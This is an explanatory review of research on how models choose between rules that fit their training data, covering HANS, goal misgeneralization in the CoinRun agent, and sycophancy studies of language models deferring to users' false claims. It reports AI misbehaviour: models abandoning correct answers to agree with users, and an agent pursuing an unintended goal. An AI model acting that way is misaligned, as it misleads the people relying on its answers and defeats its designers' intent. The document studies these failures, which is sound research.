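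In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) found a similar additive pattern when a picture contradicted a model's expectations, such as by showing an eagle instead of a parrot on a pirate's shoulder. Blurring the picture made the expected answer more likely by about the same amount whether the expectation was strong or weak. But blur and expectation together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in which answer the model gave. One likely reason is that Vankadaru and DuTell measured clarity by the amount of blur, whereas Barua and colleagues measured how much evidence the model obtained from each picture.

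The amount of blur can also be misleading because three of the models shrink every picture to a fixed size before processing it, which removes most of the blur. When Vankadaru and DuTell blurred the full-size pictures, clarity appeared to have almost no influence on these models. When they blurred the pictures after shrinking them, clarity influenced these models as much as it influenced any other model they tested.

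## Rules that agree in training and differ at test

For some models, two rules fit every training example, and the test contains the first items on which the rules give different answers.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, gave Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B 200 examples in which two numbers produce a third, such as 10 and 14 giving 12. Adding 2 to the first number or subtracting 2 from the second gives the right answer in every example. The two rules differ on test pairs such as 17 and 5, where the first gives 19 and the second gives 3. The model followed the first rule on 65.3% of the test items and the second on 34.7%.

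If the training data contain examples where the cues conflict, the right answers teach the learner which cue to trust. Children, for instance, can learn this from sentences in which word order and animacy disagree. The test result then partly reflects the data. When the rules never disagree in training, the result reflects how the learner chooses between rules that fit equally well, which researchers call its *inductive bias*. Both 3 and 19 are consistent with the training data, and one of them is wrong only because the designer had the other rule in mind.

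For the result to be clear, the two rules must also differ in only one respect. Gao and colleagues wrote the first number in Chinese numerals and the second in English words, so the model may have favoured either a position or a script.

### Word overlap as a substitute for grammar

Two rules seldom fit a large training set equally well, but they can come close. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) studies a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. In MNLI, the usual training set of about 393,000 pairs, a second sentence that uses only words from the first usually does follow. A model could therefore do well on such pairs by comparing words and ignoring grammar.

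McCoy and colleagues described three such rules of thumb and built a test set called HANS around them. It has 30,000 sentence pairs, and each rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs that test it. They took BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, trained it further (*fine-tuned* it) on MNLI, and then tested it on HANS.

| Rule: the second sentence follows if… | A pair where the rule is right | A pair where it is wrong | BERT's accuracy, rule right | BERT's accuracy, rule wrong |
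|---|---|---|---|---|
| all its words occur in the first | "The lawyer was advised by the actor." "The actor advised the lawyer." | "The doctor was paid by the actor." "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| it is an unbroken stretch of the first | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer." "Tourists helped the lawyer." | "The doctor near the actor danced." "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
| it is a complete grammatical unit of the first | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran." "The actor slept." | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

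BERT was right on 84% of ordinary MNLI pairs. Guessing would give 50% on HANS, so guessing can't explain its low scores in the last column. When the second sentence only swapped the subject and the object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", BERT always answered that the first sentence implied the second. It did better on some other constructions, scoring 50% on clauses that begin with words like "if" and "unless".

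People also found HANS harder than MNLI, but their mistakes did not follow the rules of thumb. Online participants were right on 75% of the pairs where the second sentence follows from the first and 77% of the pairs where it doesn't. Three linguists averaged 97% accuracy.

HANS lacks a useful control, which is pairs built from the same templates but with less word overlap. The second sentence in every HANS pair uses only words from the first, so a model that answered "follows" to any short, simple pair would score about the same as one that compared words. BERT's accuracy on MNLI shows that it does not answer "follows" to everything, but pairs with less overlap would be a better check.

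### Later scores on HANS

BERT's result holds up, although it varies a good deal between training runs. In *UNMASK* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning gave average accuracies of 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the three kinds of pairs where the rules fail, and the first figure had a standard deviation of 9.8 points across only three runs. The best method for reducing the problem raised the averages to 55%, 19% and 35%.

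Larger models do better but still show the same pattern. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MNLI, and both reached about 92% accuracy on ordinary pairs. On HANS, they were right on more than 99% of the pairs where the rules work, but on only 39% and 45% of those where the rules fail.

Other researchers have prompted models without fine-tuning them. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) gave GPT-4 a few solved pairs from MNLI. On pairs where the rules fail, GPT-4 scored 94% on one of the three kinds and just under 50% on the other two. Asking it to reason in words first did not help. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, gave GPT-4o no solved pairs, and it scored 82% on HANS as a whole and 91% on MNLI. Both models are well behind the best ones of late 2026.

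A prompted model has also learned from far more than MNLI, so its score is weaker evidence of how a learner chooses between rules that fit its training data. It might even have seen HANS, which has been public since 2019, although *Lost in Inference* (2024) found that such exposure had almost no effect on the scores of Llama and Mistral models.

### The coin at the end of the level

The same design works for agents that learn from rewards, where the competing rules are goals. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward, and in all 100,000 training levels it was at the far right, next to a wall. The agent therefore earned the same reward whether its goal was to get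 the coin or to go to the right-hand end.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They counted it separately from capability failures, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

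An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. To allow for this, the researchers calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would collect it. The trained agent missed the coin somewhat less often than such an agent would, so the coin may have had a little influence on its behavior.

The agent might have learned to head for the end wall, rather than to "go right" or "get the coin". To test this, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the wall, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent kept going right. Yet the agent's *critic*, the part that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different rules, even though they trained together on the same levels.

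A further experiment removed position as a cue by training an agent to find a yellow line placed at random in a maze. The agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it relied more on colour than on shape.

When the coin's position was random in just 2% of training levels, the agent missed it far less often at test, and randomising it in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent still learned to collect coins anywhere.

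The share of training levels needed to teach agents the intended goal varies between games, so 2% is not a general threshold. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents in three simple maze games and varied the share of levels that separate the two goals from 0.001% to 10%. In two of the games, agents with standard training pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough for them to pursue the intended goal.

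Rare exceptions have little effect on training because ignoring them barely lowers the score. Suppose a mouse can earn at most 1 point per level, and the cheese is away from its usual corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 points per level on average. If training stops when the average score is within 0.01 of the best possible, the mouse may therefore be left with the wrong goal.

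Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried methods that choose training levels by *regret*, which is how far the agent's score falls short of the best possible on that level. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret exactly on the levels where the cheese has moved, so it trains on them more often. In the game with the cheese in the corner, all these methods taught the agent the right goal at a share of 1%. The most elaborate version did so in all three games at every share above zero, but it needed the best possible score for each level, which is rarely known outside such games.

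### Counting the exceptions

The number of exceptions a model must see in training before it stops using an unwanted rule is a finer measure than which rule it chooses when both rules fit the training data perfectly. Two models may both choose the unwanted rule, but one may stop using it after ten exceptions while the other needs a hundred.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, used this measure on RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. They trained versions of it on between 1 million and 1 billion words of ordinary text, and also tested the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion. Each model then learned to sort sentences into two categories by a rule about grammar or a rule about the surface of the sentence. The 20 tasks paired each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features.

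In a simplified example, the training sentence "Cats that ate were chasing the mouse" belongs to category 1 and "Cats that were eating chased a mouse" belongs to category 0. A main verb ending in "-ing" and the word "the" both appear only in category 1, so a model could classify the training sentences by either one. The two rules give different answers for the test sentence "Cats that ate were chasing a mouse", which belongs to category 1 by its main verb but to category 0 by its lack of "the".

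The score is the correlation between the model's answers and the grammatical rule. It is 1 if the model always follows grammar, −1 if it always follows the surface, and 0 if it does neither consistently. When the answers and the right labels are both split evenly between the categories, this gives:

score = 2 × accuracy − 1

A model that follows grammar on 75% of the test sentences therefore scores 0.5. The test sentences came from different templates than the training sentences, which makes it harder to succeed by memorising patterns.

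Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with sentences on which the rules disagree, labelled by the grammatical rule. In a training set of 10,000 sentences, that is 10, 30 or 100 replacements.

| Words of ordinary text in training | Exceptions at which grammar overtakes the surface rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million | the change was incomplete even at 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 30 and 100 |
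| 1 billion | between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | already partly changed with none |

Models trained on more text needed fewer exceptions. The researchers also considered smaller networks for the smaller datasets, so the amount of text may not be the only cause of the difference.

The results differed greatly between surface features, which the averages don't show. Most models relied on grammar more than sentence length, even without exceptions in the training data, but relied on capitalisation much more than grammar. A "surface bias" therefore depends on the choice of surface feature, just as shape bias depends on how prominent the texture is.

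The share of exceptions also depends on which examples are counted. MNLI has 261 pairs that contradict the word-overlap rule, or 0.07% of the training set, which is below the smallest share that Warstadt and colleagues tried. But only 2,419 pairs have complete overlap, and the exceptions are 11% of those. Even so, the 11% may overstate the evidence against the rule, because 133 of the 261 exceptions have a negation in the first sentence that is missing from the second, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could treat negation as a special case and otherwise keep comparing words.

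### Predictive features and available features

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a feature that help explain why a learner would choose "go right" over "get the coin", or capital letters over grammar. A feature's *predictivity* is how often it indicates the right label in the training data, and its *availability* is how easily a model can extract it from the input. Two features that always agree in training are equally predictive, so any consistent preference between them must come from something else.

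The researchers generated artificial data from two hidden numbers so that they could vary the two properties separately. The sign of the first number, the *core* feature, gave the right category 90% of the time. The sign of the second, the *shortcut*, was right 90% of the time or less. They turned each number into a pattern of 100 values and added the two patterns to make the input. Multiplying the shortcut's pattern by a constant made the shortcut more available. This adds no information, so an ideal classifier would not change its answers.

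They tested trained networks on an even grid of combinations, in which the two features disagree half of the time. Their measure, with the sums written as shares of answers, is:

reliance on shortcut = |2 × share matching shortcut − 1| − |2 × share matching core − 1|

shortcut bias = network's reliance − ideal classifier's reliance

Suppose a network is always right when the features agree and follows the shortcut in 80% of the conflicts. It matches the shortcut on 90% of all items and the core feature on 60%, so its reliance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The ideal classifier also uses the shortcut, because the core feature is sometimes wrong. If it follows the shortcut in 40% of the conflicts, its reliance is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the network's bias is 0.8. Despite its name, this "reliance" measures dominance. Subtracting the ideal classifier's figure is useful because following a less predictive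 cue in some conflicts is not a mistake in itself.

When both features were right 90% of the time, networks preferred the more available one. If that feature was amplified enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. For example, they were biased towards a shortcut that was right 85% of the time when its pattern was 64 times as strong. Deeper networks were more biased, and purely linear networks showed almost no bias.

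Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues also derived a rule for a simplified network with one hidden layer. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of availability *a* and separation *μ*, where *μ* is the distance between a category's average and the boundary, in standard deviations. Separation is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for a shortcut that is right 85% of the time. The network would therefore be more sensitive to the shortcut if the shortcut's availability were 1.24 times that of the other feature. The derivation relies on several approximations and predicts which feature has more influence, but not how much more. The difference may be tiny near that ratio.

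In pictures, a feature can be more available because it covers more pixels. A network that sorted images by the colours of a circle and a square relied more on the colour of the larger object, even when that colour was somewhat less predictive. The researchers then trained networks to recognise kinds of birds in photographs where the background often matched the bird. The background influenced the networks more than its predictivity justified, so the researchers concluded that it was more available than the bird. On its own this reasoning is circular, because it infers availability from the reliance that availability is supposed to explain. More convincingly, the researchers then found that making the bird larger, removing parts of the background or taking away the background's colour each raised accuracy on pictures where bird and background disagreed.

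*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still share no formal definition of a shortcut, and argues that any definition must compare features with each other. In the coin example, running right is a shortcut only because the designer wanted the agent to look for something harder to find.

### Missing ability or missing examples

BERT's failure on HANS does not necessarily reflect a bias toward comparing words. BERT may be unable to process the grammar, or it may not have learned from MNLI that grammar matters here.

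When two rules fit the training data equally well, the second explanation is always true, because no training example favours the intended rule. This is compatible with the learner having a preference, which determines the rule it learns when the examples don't. Researchers can study the preference by giving different learners the same ambiguous examples, as Warstadt and colleagues did. They can also change the training data so that it favours one rule, for instance by retraining a network on stylised images whose texture is uninformative.

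Experiments need to test separately whether a model can learn a feature and whether it prefers to use it. Warstadt and colleagues first trained every model to sort sentences by a single feature, with no competing rule, and left out results for features that a model could not learn. Most models learned most features, including many models that later chose the surface rule. Models needed far less text to learn to recognise the grammatical features than to start preferring them.

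Gao and colleagues showed that one model could learn either of two rules from the same 200 examples. During training, they rewarded the right answer after a true description of the rule ("use the first number") and penalised it after a false one. When tested without a description, the model followed the first rule 96% of the time if that was the intended rule, and the second rule 100% of the time if they had reversed the descriptions. An inability to learn one of the rules therefore did not cause the model's original 65 to 35 split between them.

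McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to MNLI, about 8% of MNLI's size, and BERT then scored almost 100% on all parts of HANS. BERT might have memorised the templates, so they repeated the training with some sentence types left out of the added pairs. BERT's accuracy on swapped subjects and objects rose from 0% to 100%, even though the added pairs contained no such swaps. But its accuracy on one kind of passive sentence fell from 100% to 0%. The only passives left in the added pairs were ones where the second sentence does not follow from the first, so BERT had probably learned a new rule of thumb about passives.

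*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) likewise raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% on sentence pairs where the word-overlap rule fails, by adding training examples that showed the role of grammar.

Success after extra training shows that a model can learn the grammar, but not that it already knew it. McCoy and colleagues argue that BERT did already know it, because other tests had found that it could match verbs to their subjects. Changing a model's activations is a way to test for existing knowledge without retraining. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) amplified components that help the small model Gemma 3 1B process grammar, and its accuracy on HANS rose from 52.3% to 54.9%. This gain is too small to show that unused knowledge of grammar explains much of the failure.

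The CoinRun agent clearly kept its ability to run, jump and avoid enemies. Whether it could recognise a coin is less certain, since it never needed to. The critic's estimates were about the same with and without a coin in view. The experiment with 2% of the coins moved shows that such an agent can learn to find coins, but it doesn't show that the original agent recognised the coin and ran past it anyway. Training a probe to locate the coin from the original agent's activations would help show whether it could recognise coins.

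## A user's opinion against the correct answer

*Sycophancy* here means that a language model adopts a user's unsupported claim over the answer it would otherwise give. A typical test prompt asks a multiple-choice question whose answer is C and adds "I believe the answer is B". If the model answers C to the plain question and B after the suggestion, it has followed the user's opinion.

Ethan Perez and colleagues brought the term "sycophancy" into AI research in 2022. They put invented users into their prompts, such as a 38-year-old PhD candidate in computer science at MIT, and checked whether a model's answers shifted to suit the person. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues also challenged models after they had answered, with questions such as "Are you sure?", and checked whether they abandoned correct answers. They traced the behaviour partly to training models on people's ratings of their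 responses, because people tend to give higher ratings to responses that agree with them.

Both designs can measure things other than sycophancy. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues point out in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (2025) that a model's answers to the invented users may reflect personalisation, since an answer can reasonably differ between a PhD candidate and a child. The follow-up question is hard to distinguish from an ordinary test of whether a model's answers are stable.

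### When following the user is reasonable

A bigger difficulty is that a user's claim is also evidence. Suppose a question has ten options and a model gives B a probability of 5%. Someone who answers such questions correctly 90% of the time then says that the answer is B. If that person's mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong options, Bayes' rule gives:

new probability of B = (0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1/9) = 81%

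The model should now answer B, even if B is wrong. If the person is right only half of the time, the probability of B rises to 32%, and if they are right 20% of the time, it rises to 11%. *Warranted updating* means changing an answer because new information gives good reason to. Whether an update is warranted depends on the evidence available at the time, not on whether the new answer is correct.

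Sycophancy tests usually don't state how accurate the user is, so nobody can calculate how far the model should shift its answer toward the user's opinion. Researchers have therefore compared how models respond to the same claim when it comes from the user and when it comes from other sources.

### The user against a stranger

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asked models for the probability of an outcome in three versions of the same prompt. One version contained no opinion, one included a named stranger's belief that the outcome would occur, and one included the same belief in the first person ("I believe"). The questions had no certain answer, such as how an unfinished negotiation would end or whether an action in a short story was moral.

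The table shows how far each opinion moved the models' estimates, in log-odds. A shift of 0.32 would raise a 50% probability to 58%, and a shift of 1.16 would raise it to 76%.

| Model | Effect of a stranger's opinion | Extra effect when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
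| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |

The user's opinion affected every model more than a stranger's did. For GPT-4o mini, though, most of the shift also appeared when the opinion was a stranger's. Without that comparison, the whole shift would have seemed to come from the opinion being the user's.

The stranger's opinion is an imperfect control. Atwell and colleagues note that mentioning only one person's opinion may hint that the user shares it, so some of the stranger's effect may also be deference to the user. Some of the extra effect of the user's opinion could also be reasonable, because users may know more about their own negotiations than a stranger does.

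The researchers also compared the models' estimates with a Bayesian standard. They asked each model how likely the outcome was before a piece of evidence, and how likely that evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. Suppose the outcome is that a buyer and a seller reach a deal, and the evidence is that the buyer's budget has grown. A model puts the chance of a deal at 40% beforehand. It thinks the budget would grow in 60% of the cases that end in a deal and in 20% of the others. Its own figures then imply:

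chance of a deal = (0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 67%

Suppose the correct probability of a deal is 67%. If the model's estimate is 50% with the evidence alone and 65% when the user also predicts a deal, the user's opinion has reduced the error from 17 percentage points to 2. If the estimate rises from 75% to 85% instead, the error has grown from 8 points to 18. Atwell and colleagues found that users' opinions generally reduced the error where a model had adjusted its estimate too little in response to the evidence, and increased it where a model had adjusted too much, because raising an estimate that is already too high must make it worse.

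This standard leaves the user's opinion out of the evidence. Suppose the user predicts a deal in 70% of the cases that end in a deal and 30% of those that don't. When the user predicts a deal, the odds of one should rise from 2:1 to about 4.7:1, a probability of 82%. A model that moved to 82% would be following Bayes' rule, yet BASIL would record an error of 16 points. The error therefore measures how far an opinion moves a model from the answer that the other evidence supports, but not whether the model moved too far.

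### Changing the source, the channel and the audience

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that sycophancy is a fault in a generally useful process, in which models revise their answers based on the prompt. The fault is that they give a user's bare assertion too much weight. On this view, approval-seeking explains less of sycophancy than researchers have supposed.

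The experiment tested four frontier models (Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6) on difficult multiple-choice questions, and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly without a suggestion. It then added a sentence in favour of a wrong option. This was the wrong option that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, rated most highly, so that the suggestion would be plausible.

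The sentence attributed the claim to the user, to a friend or other person without credentials, to an expert, to a textbook or similar reference, or to several independent sources that agreed. In another version, the model called a lookup tool, which returned the wrong answer. Models adopted false claims from all of these sources, but they did so far more often from credible sources than from the user, and more often from the user than from the person without credentials.

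Models also followed an independent source more often when the prompt said it was more accurate (right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time). Bayes' rule requires such an increase, but the researchers did not calculate how large it should have been.

The lookup tool was among the most influential sources. To test whether this was because a tool's output reaches the model through a special channel, the researchers had the user report that the tool had returned the same answer. Most models shifted toward the answer nearly as much as when it came directly from the tool. The stated source of the answer therefore mattered more than the channel.

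In another test, the user and a more credible source each supported a different wrong option. The researchers swapped the options and the order of the two statements so that neither the options nor the order could favour one side. When models changed their answer, they chose the more credible source's option more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin.

These comparisons vary who makes the claim, but the user normally also reads the answer. Shapira and colleagues therefore told models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both versions, they told the models that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false claim shifted the answers by similar amounts in the two versions.

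Models could produce this result by ignoring the information about the audience. To check, the researchers asked them who would receive the answer and added a second decision to the same prompt. A risky choice earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while a safe choice always earned 0.4, so the better choice depended on the audience. In other versions the safe choice was always better, which would expose a model that picked the risky one whenever the user would receive the response. The researchers report that the models identified the audience correctly and used the information where it was relevant.

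### A model that rarely changes its mind

A model can resist a user's false claims because it judges them well or because it rarely changes its answer. To distinguish these explanations, Shapira and colleagues added questions that a model had first answered incorrectly, making up half of the set, and paired them with correct suggestions. The table shows how often two of the models adopted the suggestion.

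| Model | User's suggestion | Credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

A test that used only the user's suggestions would make Opus 5 look much better. But Opus 5 also ignored most suggestions from credible sources, half of which would have corrected a mistake.

The figures combine correct and incorrect suggestions, but they still limit what the acceptance rate for each could be. To average 98% with credible sources, Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of their wrong answers. It must also have accepted at least 56% of the user's wrong answers. Opus 5 can have accepted at most 54% of the corrections from credible sources. Neither pattern is obviously right, because how often a model should accept a professor's answer depends on how confident it has reason to be in its own.

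Opus 5 may simply have held its first answers more firmly, which would make it resist every source. To address this, the researchers compared each model with itself, with and without instructions against excessive agreement. The instructions mentioned only the user, but they made models less likely to follow both the user and credible sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 across the four models).

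### Removing a thousand weights

The two behaviours could rise and fall together without sharing any mechanism inside the model. Shapira and colleagues tested whether they share one by deleting weights, the numbers a network learns during training, from two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

They collected 512 examples in which each model had given in to a user who suggested a wrong answer or doubted the right one. For every weight, they estimated how much its removal would change the loss, which is higher when a response is less likely:

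predicted change in loss = −(weight × slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

If a weight is 0.5 and the slope is −0.02, setting the weight to zero should raise the loss by 0.01 and make the sycophantic response slightly less likely. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the others to zero, or about one weight in ten million.

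On new questions, Llama followed the user's opinion in 38% of cases, down from 57%, and Qwen did so in 29%, down from 51%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location had almost no effect. Accuracy on general tests stayed close to its original level.

The models also became less responsive to experts, textbooks and tools, even though the examples used to choose the weights contained none of these sources. The table gives the average shift in log-odds towards a suggested answer.

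| Suggestion | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer from the user | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Wrong answer from a reliable source | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Right answer from a reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, the deletion reduced the effect of reliable corrections by 53% and the effect of the user's false claims by 35%. In Qwen, the reductions were 25% and 42%, respectively. How much the deletion reduces warranted updating therefore varies considerably between models.

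The deleted weights might do something simpler than revising answers, such as copying an option named in the prompt. The results for doubt help test this, because a user who only says that C is wrong names no alternative to copy. In Llama, deleting the weights reduced the effect of doubt by only 11 to 17%, which is compatible with copying. In Qwen, it reduced the effect by 34 to 41%, so copying is unlikely to be the whole explanation for that model.

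Shapira and colleagues also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. Between 30% and 39% of the selected weights matched those chosen from the sycophantic examples, compared with 70 to 85% when the original selection was repeated with different examples and about 1% when weights were selected for factual recall. Sycophancy and accepting claims from reliable sources thus share some weights, but far fewer than two selections for the same behaviour do.

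### Does expertise matter?

The earlier study *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a user's stated credentials made almost no difference. Seven models with roughly 7 billion parameters agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, on questions from 57 academic subjects. When users introduced themselves as beginners, as people with some experience, or as experts such as professors, no model's rate of agreement changed by more than 4.4 percentage points.

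The models in this study were older and much smaller than the four that Shapira and colleagues mainly tested. That cannot be the full explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B appear in both studies. Reliable sources moved Llama 16% further than the user did, and Qwen 53% further (see the table above). A difference as small as Llama's might not show up in a count of final answers, which is what Wang and colleagues reported.

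Their choice of questions could also have hidden an effect of expertise. They counted every question, including those a model could not answer by itself, where it may accept any suggestion. One model agreed with the user 95.1% of the time, which left little room for expertise to increase the rate.

The most important difference is probably who had the credentials. In the 2025 study, users described their own expertise. The users in the 2026 study never claimed any, and the experts were always other people:

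| Who holds the opinion | No stated credentials | Stated expertise |
|---|---|---|
| The user | both studies | 2025 study |
| Someone else | 2026 study | both studies |

Both studies found that the user's opinion had more influence than that of another person with the same expertise. Wang and colleagues found that a first-person opinion won agreement 13.6% more often, and Shapira and colleagues found the effect when neither person had credentials. The studies disagree only about expertise, and neither tested how a frontier model responds to a user who claims to be a professor. A model might reasonably discount that claim because anyone can type it, but the same reason applies to "a professor says the answer is B", which the frontier models often followed.

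Wang and colleagues offer an explanation based on the models' activations. In a late layer of Llama, the average activations for the three levels of expertise were very similar, so they conclude that models do not encode the user's expertise. The evidence is too narrow to support that conclusion, since earlier layers might still contain the information. The conclusion would be more convincing if a probe had failed to recover the level of expertise from any layer.

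### Training models to resist

If sycophancy and warranted updating depend on the same mechanisms, training a model against one may damage the other. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, using four small models and four sets of questions. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" When it answered incorrectly, it received a reference note that supported the right answer. The researchers measured how often each message changed the model's answer.

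They then trained the models to keep a correct answer under pressure. The training made three of the models give in less often on all four sets of questions, but in nine of these 12 cases at least one measure of warranted updating fell. Some of the losses were only a point or two. The largest was on a set of factual claims to verify, where Llama 3.1 8B gave in 33 percentage points less often but also corrected its mistakes 54 points less often when it received a note. The training failed for the fourth model, Qwen3 8B, which gave in more often afterwards.

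A likely reason is that two rules fit the training examples equally well. The right response was always to keep the earlier answer, so a model could learn either to resist unsupported pressure or never to change its answer. The same ambiguity arose for the agent that learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Examples that separate the rules should help, and Ma and colleagues tried this by training on pressure and evidence together. On the factual claims, Llama's rate of giving in then fell by 26 points, with no loss in its ability to update. But across all four models, joint training led to a trade-off in seven of the 16 cases.

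The trade-off does not always occur, even without joint training. On questions about little-known people and things, training only against pressure reduced how often Llama gave in by 42 points and increased how often it used evidence by about 10 points.

Ma and colleagues also found that the components most responsible for the two behaviours overlapped heavily. On one set of questions, between 32 and 45 of the top 50 neurons were the same. The overlap probably overstates how much the two behaviours share, because the researchers compared both situations with a conversation that had no second message, so components that respond to any follow-up would appear in both lists.

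Other ways of reducing sycophancy have side effects too. When Shapira and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to avoid being overly agreeable, the share of suggestions it followed fell from 57% to 22%, but its accuracy on a general test of academic knowledge also fell, from 57% to 36%. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B to give consistent probabilities whether or not the prompt included an opinion. The extra effect of the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the effect of a stranger's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66.

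### Scoring deference on a scale

The possibility of a stubborn model also complicates comparisons between products. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how closely the support a model expresses for a claim follows the user's apparent belief. They wrote 32 messages about each of 349 claims, ranging from sceptical to convinced, and had other language models judge the probability that each message and each reply implied. For every claim, they then fitted a line:

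log-odds implied by the reply = constant + slope × log-odds implied by the user's message

The Pander Score is the average slope times 100. At a score of 20, raising the user's confidence in a claim from 50% to 90% raises the confidence expressed in the model's reply from 50% to about 61%. The score therefore measures partial deference, such as a reply that becomes vaguer without endorsing the claim.

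The researchers wanted to exclude cases where a model had good reason to change its answer, so they chose public questions on which users were unlikely to know anything new and discarded messages that contained evidence. Among leading models in August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 1, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 16 and GLM-5.2 scored 28.

Scores rose for every model when the user assigned a task that presupposed the claim, such as writing a sign that repeats an exaggerated health statistic. On these tasks, Claude Fable 5 scored 19 and GLM-5.2 scored 70. The researchers kept only tasks where the truth seemed to matter, because a user who asks for debating points does not need a correction. Even so, text written on a user's behalf is weaker evidence of deference than a direct answer. The scores also depended on the judge, with one of the two scoring every model 6 to 34 points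 higher than the other did.

Botas and colleagues acknowledge that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could do well on their test. Claude Fable 5's score of 1 shows that its replies in conversation barely depended on the user's belief. Finding out whether the model would change its mind for a good reason requires a second test in which the message includes evidence.

### Agreement and praise

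Sycophancy also commonly means flattery, but a model that agrees too readily does not necessarily flatter. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, studied three behaviours: repeating a user's false claim, repeating a true one, and praising the user. For each behaviour, they took a model's average activations when it showed the behaviour and subtracted the average when it did not. Adding this difference to the model's activations strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting it has the opposite effect.

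Each behaviour responded mainly to its own adjustment. In Qwen3 30B, the adjustment that strengthened agreement with false claims changed the rate of that agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, and changed each of the other two behaviours by an average of about one point at most. The behaviours separated less cleanly in Llama 3.1 8B, where the adjustment for praise changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

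Shapira and colleagues' results support the distinction between agreement and praise. When they deleted the weights that made models give in on factual questions, both models deferred less on facts, but the deletion had no consistent effect on flattering feedback. Both models became more positive about users' mathematics.

Vennemeyer and colleagues could suppress a model's agreement with false claims separately from its agreement with true ones. But their main experiments used only questions to which the model already knew the answer, so agreeing with a true claim did not require the model to change its answer. The results therefore do not show that sycophancy can be reduced without harming warranted updating, and they do not conflict with the trade-off that Ma and colleagues found.

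### Whether to call it sycophancy

Batzner and colleagues object to the name "sycophancy" because a sycophant, in ordinary use, is insincere and wants to gain favour, and none of the studies they reviewed asked people whether they saw the models' answers this way. They suggest terms such as "agreeableness bias" for experiments that measure only the answers. Their case seems stronger because experts and textbooks also influence models, and a model that follows a textbook is not flattering anyone.

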